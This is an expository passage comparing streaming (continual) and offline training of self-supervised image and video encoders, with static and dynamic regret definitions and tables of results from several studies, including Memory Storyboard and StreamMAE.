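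Word meanings can blur in the same way. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the late 20th century. A model trained on the whole century may mix the two senses and misread texts from either period. The researchers call this lookback bias, and they trained their model only on text from 1976 to 1995 to avoid it.

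Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, compared two ways of training with equal numbers of updates and equal batch sizes. One model trained on a mixture of all the tasks so far. The other started from scratch on each new task and used only that task's data. The figures are averages over the whole learning period, in per cent, and measure performance on the current task:

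| Sequence of tasks | All data so far | Current task only |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAR, photographs that change gradually | 68.1 | 46.5 |
| Five unrelated image datasets | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| Ten robot-arm tasks (success rate) | 27.4 | 51.4 |

Old data helped when the classes stayed the same but hurt when the tasks had little in common. Training on old data gives a model a head start on a new task, but if the tasks conflict, it also leaves the model with a lasting error. The head start matters less the longer the new task continues. On CLEAR, where the tasks hardly conflict, quadrupling the training time per task reduced the advantage of using all the data from about 22 points to about 10.

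A model trained on a window of recent tasks falls between the two extremes. In a simulation where the best solution drifted randomly, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted a single update, 17 when it lasted ten, and one when it lasted 1,000. An evaluator who suspects strong drift can therefore add a second offline reference, trained only on a recent window, with its length chosen on the tuning part of the stream. If this reference beats the one trained on everything on current data, the latter is not an upper bound for adaptation. For a claim about retention, the model trained on everything remains the natural reference, as Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues acknowledge.

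Offline training can even produce a worse model than the one it started from. In *ContinualDrive*, every shuffled run did better than the matching sequential run in simulated driving, where the planner's decisions affect what happens next. But none beat the starting checkpoint, which hadn't trained on any of the new groups. A team that treated the shuffled run as the best possible result would have missed that the planner did better on this test without further training.

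### Regret against a fixed and a changing comparator

The theory of online learning has a precise way to state these comparisons. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator chosen in hindsight. Static regret compares the learner with the best single model for the whole stream:

$$R^{\text{static}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(f_t)-\min_{f}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(f)$$

Dynamic regret compares it with a sequence of models $u_1,\dots,u_T$ that may change over time, often the best model for each moment:

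$$R^{\text{dyn}}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(f_t)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u_t)$$

In the article stream, the best fixed estimate has a loss of 2,000 bits, and a comparator that switches from 90% to 10% at the right moment has a loss of about 940. One learner estimates the share from all the articles so far. A second learner does the same but detects the change 50 articles after it happens and restarts its count.

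| Learner | Total cost (bits) | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 2,005 | 5 | 1,065 |
| Starts afresh after the change | 1,065 | −935 | 125 |

The first learner looks almost perfect by static regret because it nearly matches the best fixed offline model, but its dynamic regret shows that it adapted very badly. The second learner has negative static regret because it beats that model by a wide margin. Low static regret is therefore good evidence that a learner did well when the stream is stable, but weak evidence when the stream drifts.

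Dynamic regret guarantees must allow for the amount of drift. For convex losses, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues cite a bound of order $T^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}$, where $V_T$ measures the total change over $T$ steps. If a stream is eight times as long with the same total change, the bound is four times as large, so the regret per example can halve. Under steady drift, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the stream, like Zhang and colleagues' bound. The penalty for switching between readouts grows only logarithmically because its comparator chooses among a few readouts and switches only a few times.

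The comparator for static regret is supposed to know the future, so the full-corpus offline model is suitable here. One offline run on the whole stream is enough, with no retraining on prefixes. The evaluator has to label the result as a comparison with hindsight, and should compute both losses on held-out examples from every period, because a large network could memorise its training data and make the comparator's loss almost zero.

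For dynamic regret, the evaluator can train a separate model on each period, as Iovine and colleagues did for their ratio. Each is only an estimate of the best model for its period. If a period contains few examples, a model trained on it alone may be worse than a streaming model that learned from all the earlier periods, so the measured dynamic regret can be negative too.

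## How streaming and offline training have compared in experiments

Since 2021, at least six studies have trained image or video encoders both on a stream and offline, and their results seem to conflict. In some, the streaming encoder scored about one point below the offline reference. In others it learned almost nothing, and in a few it beat the reference. Most of these encoders were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels from tasks built from the data itself, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The studies differ in how similar neighbouring examples in the stream were, how much old data the model could reuse, and how closely the reference matched the streaming run.

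### Chunks of shuffled images

The most favourable early result for streaming comes from Hu, Yan and colleagues (2021), who trained more than 500 models for *How Well Does Self-Supervised Pre-Training Perform with Streaming Data?* Their main method, MoCo-v2, is contrastive: it trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and dissimilar vectors to different images. They split ImageNet into four chunks in three ways: at random, by randomly chosen classes, and by class so that the classes in different chunks were as unlike as possible. A fourth stream consisted of images in five styles, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, presented one style after another.

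The sequential model trained on one chunk at a time, for 200 passes, and kept its weights when it moved on. The reference trained for 200 passes on all the chunks together, so by the end both had processed the same number of images, counting repeats. The table shows how far the sequential model trailed after four chunks, in points of linear-probe accuracy averaged over 12 other image datasets:

| Stream | Self-supervised training | Training with labels |
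|---|---|---|
| Random chunks | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| Random classes | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Dissimilar classes | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Dissimilar classes, with a penalty on changing important weights | 3.2 | not reported |
| The same, with replay of 10% of each earlier chunk | 2.1 | not reported |

On the stream of changing styles, replay alone closed the gap with offline training. Hu and colleagues concluded that offline training may be unnecessary for self-supervised models. They suggest that these models forget less than supervised ones because training leads them to weights that can change slightly with little harm. When they shifted the weights slightly, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell by at most 8% to 14% for the self-supervised models and 19% to 47% for the supervised ones. This result is consistent with their explanation but does not establish the cause.

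The conclusion applies to a mild kind of stream, in which the distribution changed only three times and the model could shuffle each chunk of about 320,000 images and revisit it 200 times. With eight chunks the gap grew, though replay reduced it. Sequential training saves time only for a team that wants a new model after every chunk. It took about 16.5 hours per chunk, or about 66 hours for all four, while retraining from scratch after each chunk would take about 161 hours. Training the reference once on all four chunks took 66.6 hours.

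### Streams of near-duplicate frames

Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta found much larger losses in *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning* (2022). They built three streams, each to isolate one difficulty: images that arrive only once, neighbouring frames that look alike, and classes that change over time. They used SimSiam, which pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of an image but does not push those of different images apart.

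They also tried two replay buffers. A plain buffer keeps the most recent images. A "minimum redundancy" buffer, when full, finds the stored image whose vector lies closest to another stored image's vector and discards it. These are linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, with buffers of about 64,000 images:

| Stream | No buffer | Plain buffer | Minimum redundancy buffer | Shuffled reference |
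|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million Flickr photographs | 32.3 | 41.8 | not reported | 41.9 |
| 1 million Flickr photographs | 8.0 | 36.4 | not reported | 41.7 |
| Video clips, 16 frames in a row from each | 17.7 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Video clips, 64 frames in a row from each | 7.6 | 11.7 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| KrishnaCAM, one student's head camera over nine months | 0.4 | 1.7 | 17.9 | 19.2 |

On the Flickr streams, the model without a buffer made far fewer updates than the reference, only a tenth as many with 20 million photographs. Most of its deficit there therefore came from too little training, which a buffer holding 0.3% of the stream almost entirely made up for. On the video streams, the model without a buffer made five passes and as many updates as the reference, so the order of the frames must have caused its deficit. On KrishnaCAM, it scored barely above the 0.1% expected from random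 guessing.

A plain buffer helped on some streams and not others because it holds many different scenes only if the scene changes quickly enough. Suppose two neighbouring frames show the same scene with probability $p$, and two frames $k$ apart do so with probability $p^k$. If $p=0.999$, a random pair from a batch of 256 consecutive frames shows the same scene 92% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pair from a buffer of 65,536 recent frames. If the scene changes a hundred times more slowly ($p=0.99999$), a random pair from the buffer shows the same scene 81% of the time, so sampling from it hardly helps. The minimum redundancy buffer avoids this by keeping unusual frames for longer.

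To build the stream with changing classes, Purushwalkam and colleagues divided 14 million ImageNet images into four groups of related classes and blended each group into the next. Models forgot earlier groups under every method, but forgot least with the minimum redundancy buffer. The researchers compared only streaming methods on this stream, so the results don't measure the gap to offline training.

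### Larger gains from a better memory

*Memory Storyboard* (Yang and Ren, 2025) later improved the memory further. It trained encoders from random weights on KrishnaCAM and on SAYCam, 221 hours of video from a camera on a young child's head. Each batch of 512 frames contained 64 new ones, and most of the rest came from a long-term memory that samples uniformly from the whole past. This memory held at most 50,000 frames, or 0.27% of SAYCam and 2% of KrishnaCAM.

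Their method also divides recent video into segments of about three minutes, each a coherent scene, and trains the encoder to give frames from one segment similar vectors. They combined it with SimSiam and with SimCLR, a contrastive method. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, with the larger memory. All the offline references made as many updates as the streaming models:

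| Video and base method | No memory | Plain memory | Memory Storyboard | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAYCam, SimCLR | 2.2 | 23.8 | 26.9 | 30.4 |
| SAYCam, SimSiam | 1.5 | 14.4 | 28.9 | 20.9 |
| KrishnaCAM, SimCLR | 1.4 | 22.4 | 25.4 | 23.8 |
| KrishnaCAM, SimSiam | 1.9 | 14.1 | 25.5 | 22.3 |

The streaming model beats the offline one in three of the four rows, but only the streaming model was trained with the additional segment-based objective. The plain-memory results better show the effect of frame order, because both sides use the same base method. There the streaming model trails by 1.4 to 8.2 points. The segment objective improves the streaming model, but it might also raise the offline scores, which Yang and Ren did not test.

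The result also depends on which offline model is used for comparison. Memory Storyboard with SimSiam beat offline SimSiam on every readout task. Offline SimCLR was stronger on SAYCam, and it stayed ahead of the better streaming model at classifying objects in the child's own video (59.5% against 56.3%).

Both studies used KrishnaCAM, and their results also show how much depends on which frames the buffer keeps. In Purushwalkam and colleagues' experiments, SimSiam scored 1.7% with a buffer of the latest 64,000 frames. In Yang and Ren's, it scored 14.1% with 50,000 frames drawn from the whole stream so far. The encoders and frame rates also differed, but the wider coverage probably explains much of the gap.

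### Consecutive frames without a memory

Carreira and colleagues went further and removed both the memory and the large batch. On segmentation one step ahead, as an earlier table showed, their streaming model had a higher in-stream score than a model trained on shuffled clips one at a time (.463 against .376). It was also slightly ahead on held-out video (.312 against .302), but segmentation was its best task. These are all the out-of-stream results:

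| Task | Better is | Streaming, one step ahead | Shuffled, one step ahead | Streaming, four steps ahead | Shuffled, four steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, indoor video | higher | .312 | .302 | .241 | .227 |
| Future frames, indoor video | lower | .012 | .013 | .061 | .060 |
| Future frames, first-person video | lower | .021 | .018 | .066 | .056 |
| Depth, indoor video | lower | 2.038 | 2.012 | 2.097 | 2.034 |

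The streaming model was ahead in three of the eight comparisons. It roughly matched the shuffled model on indoor video but was clearly behind on first-person video. When the shuffled model trained on 16 clips at a time, it scored .398 on held-out segmentation one step ahead, far above both the streaming model and the shuffled model trained on one clip at a time, although it made a sixteenth as many updates.

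The two models also differed in more than frame order. The shuffled model used AdamW, a standard optimiser with momentum, and started from an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. The streaming model used an optimiser without momentum, updated its weights every 16 steps, and started from an encoder pre-trained to predict future frames of shuffled video. In separate runs on the stream, the two sets of starting weights gave almost equal out-of-stream segmentation scores (.320 for ImageNet and .313 for video), so the optimiser and update frequency are more likely reasons for the streaming model's small lead.

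Carreira and colleagues also tested each training recipe on the other kind of data. The standard recipe failed on the stream, and the best result came from their own recipe on shuffled data. Their recipe made streaming possible, but training on the data in order still reduced performance.

Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, took up the problem of similar gradients that Carreira and colleagues had found. To keep the weights from moving too far in one direction, Han and colleagues subtract from each gradient $g_t$ the part that points along a running average $c$ of earlier gradients:

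$$u_t=g_t-\frac{g_t\cdot c_{t-1}}{c_{t-1}\cdot c_{t-1}}\,c_{t-1},\qquad c_t=0.9\,c_{t-1}+0.1\,g_t$$

The optimiser then uses $u_t$. On shuffled data, $g_t$ and $c_{t-1}$ are nearly at right angles and little changes.

To measure the effect, they trained a video encoder from random weights to reconstruct hidden patches of short clips, with 260,000 updates in every run. They ordered the clips in two ways. In the first, neighbouring clips of one video went into the same batch. In the second, each batch took one clip from each of 512 videos, and the next batch took the following clips from the same videos. These are linear-probe accuracies, in per cent, for recognising actions in Something-Something, a set of short videos of people handling objects:

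| Order of the training clips | Something-Something, AdamW | Something-Something, orthogonal | Kinetics, AdamW | Kinetics, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 19.0 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 21.4 |
| Neighbours in the same batch | 16.4 | 18.4 | 19.3 | 20.5 |
| Neighbours in consecutive batches | 9.5 | 10.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |

The orthogonal optimiser raises the model trained on neighbours in the same batch from 16.4% to 18.4%, close to the 19.0% of ordinary shuffled training. But it also raises the shuffled model to 21.0%, so the gap between them stays at 2.6 points. The method helped training in general but, at least on this measure, did little to reduce the harm from training on ordered data. With an attentive probe, however, the gap on Something-Something narrowed from 8.8 points to 6.7.

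A second experiment took a good image encoder and trained it on the frames of a video of a walk through Venice, in order, using a self-supervised method called DoRA. The encoder's nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.4% to 1.8% with AdamW and to 51.8% with the orthogonal optimiser. The orthogonal optimiser prevented a collapse, but the encoder was still less accurate than before the training.

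Han and colleagues also repeated one of Carreira and colleagues' experiments, in which a model predicts first-person video 0.64 seconds ahead. With the same settings, they got an out-of-stream error of .026, while the original error was .073. The three optimisers they then compared differed much less, with errors from .023 to .026, so absolute scores from different laboratories may not be comparable.

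### Similar frames within a batch

In the fullest comparison so far, from September 2026, Martinović and colleagues trained masked autoencoders from random weights on video of a 12-hour walk through London. The model had no long-term memory, only a window of the latest 2,048 frames, about nine minutes of video. The window moved forward by one frame per update, and each update used a random quarter of it. Each frame therefore stayed in the window for 2,048 updates and was used in about 512 of them, about as often as in the offline reference. "One pass" in this study means one pass of the window through the video.

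The ImageNet test in the previous section showed that a sliding window does no harm when the images in it are unrelated. For a tighter comparison, the researchers repeated the test on the London frames. They trained one model on the frames in their original order, a second on the same frames shuffled once and then read through the sliding window, and a third offline. They measured the similarity between frames using vectors from another pre-trained encoder. Within a batch, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of frames, and between batches, they took each frame's closest match in the next batch. The last two columns give the overlap scores, in per cent, for labelling pixels in Cityscapes street scenes after fine-tuning, where higher is better.

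| Training order | Similarity within a batch | Similarity between batches | Cityscapes, ViT-S | Cityscapes, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | .171 | .738 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| Shuffled once, then sliding window | .171 | .999 | 63.9 | 68.8 |
| Original order, sliding window | .665 | 1.000 | 61.3 | 58.2 |

Raising the similarity between batches to almost 1 made no difference, but raising the similarity within a batch was accompanied by a loss of 2.6 points for the smaller network and 10.6 for the larger one. This supports the conclusion from the ImageNet test that near-duplicates within the batch cause most of the loss in performance.

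Shuffling the frames removes the slow drift across 12 hours of walking as well as the near-duplicates, so comparing the last two rows is not enough to tell how much of the gap comes from near-duplicates and how much from forgetting. Two other results suggest that near-duplicates are the main cause. When the researchers sampled the video four times as densely, the larger network made four times as many updates on frames that were more alike, and its Cityscapes score fell from 69.0 to 65.2. Their adapted method, StreamMAE, also closed the gap without replaying any old frames, which would be surprising if forgetting were the main problem.

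StreamMAE keeps the task of reconstructing hidden patches but makes the training examples more varied. It randomly changes the colours of the frames, randomly switches off parts of the network, and crops each frame in two stages. Half the time, the first crop is whichever of four candidates has changed most since the previous frame. These changes, together with the random selection from the window, raised the smaller network's Cityscapes score from 60.8 to 63.8.

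These are the benchmark results for the smaller network after fine-tuning. ADE20K is another pixel-labelling task, with everyday scenes that resemble the London video less:

| Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Cityscapes | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 71.9 | 47.7 | 16.7 |
| Masked autoencoder, offline, same video | 77.0 | 63.5 | 25.9 |
| Masked autoencoder, offline, ImageNet | 77.4 | 64.0 | 26.9 |
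| MoCo v3 (contrastive), streaming | 68.7 | 52.0 | 19.4 |
| DINO (imitates a slower copy of itself), streaming | 72.7 | 53.2 | 23.9 |
| Masked autoencoder, streaming | 77.1 | 61.3 | 23.9 |
| The same with orthogonal gradients, streaming | 75.9 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
| Memory Storyboard, streaming | 71.0 | 49.2 | 21.6 |
| StreamMAE, streaming | 77.5 | 63.8 | 26.1 |

MoCo v3 left the encoder worse than an untrained one on ImageNet but better on the other two tasks. It was probably weak because a contrastive method treats every other frame in the batch as a different image and pushes its vector away, even when the two frames show the same street a quarter of a second apart. A masked autoencoder works on each frame separately, so near-duplicates don't cause this problem.

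StreamMAE matched the offline reference trained on the same video. Across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, both scored about 63.4 on Cityscapes, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7, while the plain streaming model scored 60.6. All three runs started from the same pre-trained checkpoint of each model, so the variation between pre-training runs is unknown.

Both references in the table were trained for as many updates as the streaming runs. On ImageNet that is only about 65 passes through the dataset, and the researchers say these references aren't fully optimised. The references used a cosine learning rate schedule, while the streaming runs used a constant learning rate.

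The same pattern appeared on three other streams, with the larger network and offline references trained on the same frames. The Cityscapes scores were:

| Video | Streaming | StreamMAE | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens, first-person | 63.2 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| City streets from a dashboard camera | 65.7 | 71.5 | 68.1 |
| KrishnaCAM | 67.9 | 72.2 | 71.7 |

The researchers compared training on a longer, 95-hour stream only with training on ImageNet, using about 650,000 updates for each. The smaller network scored higher with streaming on Cityscapes (68.0 against 65.9). The larger one scored lower with streaming on both Cityscapes (74.0 against 75.2) and ADE20K (36.5 against 39.8). Because ImageNet differs from street video in content as well as order, these figures don't show whether streaming still matches offline training on the same 95 hours.

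### Why the results disagree

The table compares the set-ups:

| Study | Kind of change in the stream | Old data the model could reuse | Starting weights | Offline reference | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | New classes or styles between shuffled chunks | The current chunk, plus 10% of earlier ones in some runs | Random | Same images and total updates | Linear probe, few-example classifier, fine-tuned object detector |
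| Purushwalkam and colleagues | Single pass, near-duplicate frames, or gradually changing classes | Buffer of 16,000 to 256,000 images | Random | Same images, shuffled, same updates as the buffered runs; none for changing classes | Linear probe |
| Carreira and colleagues | Consecutive frames of joined videos | None | Pre-trained on shuffled video | Shuffled clips from the same dataset, with another optimiser and other starting weights | The model's own output |
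| Yang and Ren | Months of head-camera video | 10,000 or 50,000 frames | Random | Same video and updates, without the segment objective | Linear classifiers, fine-tuned object detector |
| Han and colleagues, clip experiments | Clips in order, from many short videos | Repeated passes over the dataset | Random | Shuffled clips, same updates | Linear and attentive probes |
| Martinović and colleagues | Continuous walk, later other video | Latest 2,048 frames | Random | Same video or ImageNet, same updates | Mostly fine-tuning |

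The largest gaps between streaming and offline training come from near-duplicates within a batch. Hu and colleagues shuffled each chunk, so their batches were varied and the gap was about one point unless the classes changed sharply. When Purushwalkam and colleagues went from 16 to 64 consecutive frames, accuracy without a buffer fell from 17.7% to 7.6%, while the shuffled reference improved. A good buffer helps because it puts varied frames back into the batch.

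The training objective also matters. Reconstruction scored far better than the contrastive method, MoCo v3, after training on the London video, but the researchers trained an offline reference only for reconstruction. It is therefore unknown how much of MoCo v3's poor score comes from the order of the frames and how much from learning from a single video. Yang and Ren's offline SimCLR reached 30.4% on ImageNet after training on the child's video, so contrastive training can learn from everyday footage when the frames are shuffled.

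The measured gap between streaming and offline training depends on both the readout and the test data. Attentive probing revealed a difference between encoders that did not show up when the same encoders were fine-tuned on ImageNet. Only Carreira and colleagues compared streaming with shuffled training on the stream as it arrived, and the streaming model had its clearest lead there. The other comparisons tested the encoder after training, mostly on outside datasets, which would not show any advantage in adapting to current data.

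Several claims that streaming has caught up with offline training share a weakness, because researchers improved only the streaming side. Memory Storyboard added a segment objective and StreamMAE added extra variation, while their offline baselines used the plain method. When Han and colleagues applied their improvement to both sides, the gap on the linear probe stayed the same. StreamMAE's additions target a problem that shuffled batches don't have, so they may help offline training less, but random colour changes are common in offline training too. The missing experiment would apply StreamMAE's recipe to the shuffled London frames, with the same number of updates.

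In Han and colleagues' clip experiments, the worst order was the one with varied batches and similar neighbouring batches, but similarity between neighbouring batches did no harm on the London frames. Both studies trained the model to reconstruct hidden patches. The results may differ because the sliding window replaced one frame per update, whereas Han and colleagues kept the same 512 videos for several updates (four on Something-Something, seven on Kinetics) and then replaced them all at once. The penalty was also small on Kinetics (18.7% against 20.3%), and on Something-Something it shrank when they cut the batch size to 128 and trained for four times as many updates. Han and colleagues found that consecutive gradients were strongly similar with DoRA, while Martinović and colleagues found them slightly opposed with a masked autoencoder on the stream. That may explain why orthogonal gradients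 lowered the smaller network's Cityscapes score on the London video (from 61.3 to 58.3) and raised the larger network's (from 58.2 to 60.6). Nobody has yet compared the sliding window with Han and colleagues' batch order using the same model and dataset.

Slow drift also needs a separate test. An evaluator could cut the London video into 12 one-hour blocks, keep the blocks in order, and shuffle the frames within each. At 3.75 frames per second, this requires storing only 13,500 frames at a time. The batches would contain few near-duplicates, but the model would still see the hours in order, without returning to earlier ones. If it matched the offline reference, near-duplicates would account for the whole gap between streaming and offline training. If it fell short, the remaining gap would measure forgetting.
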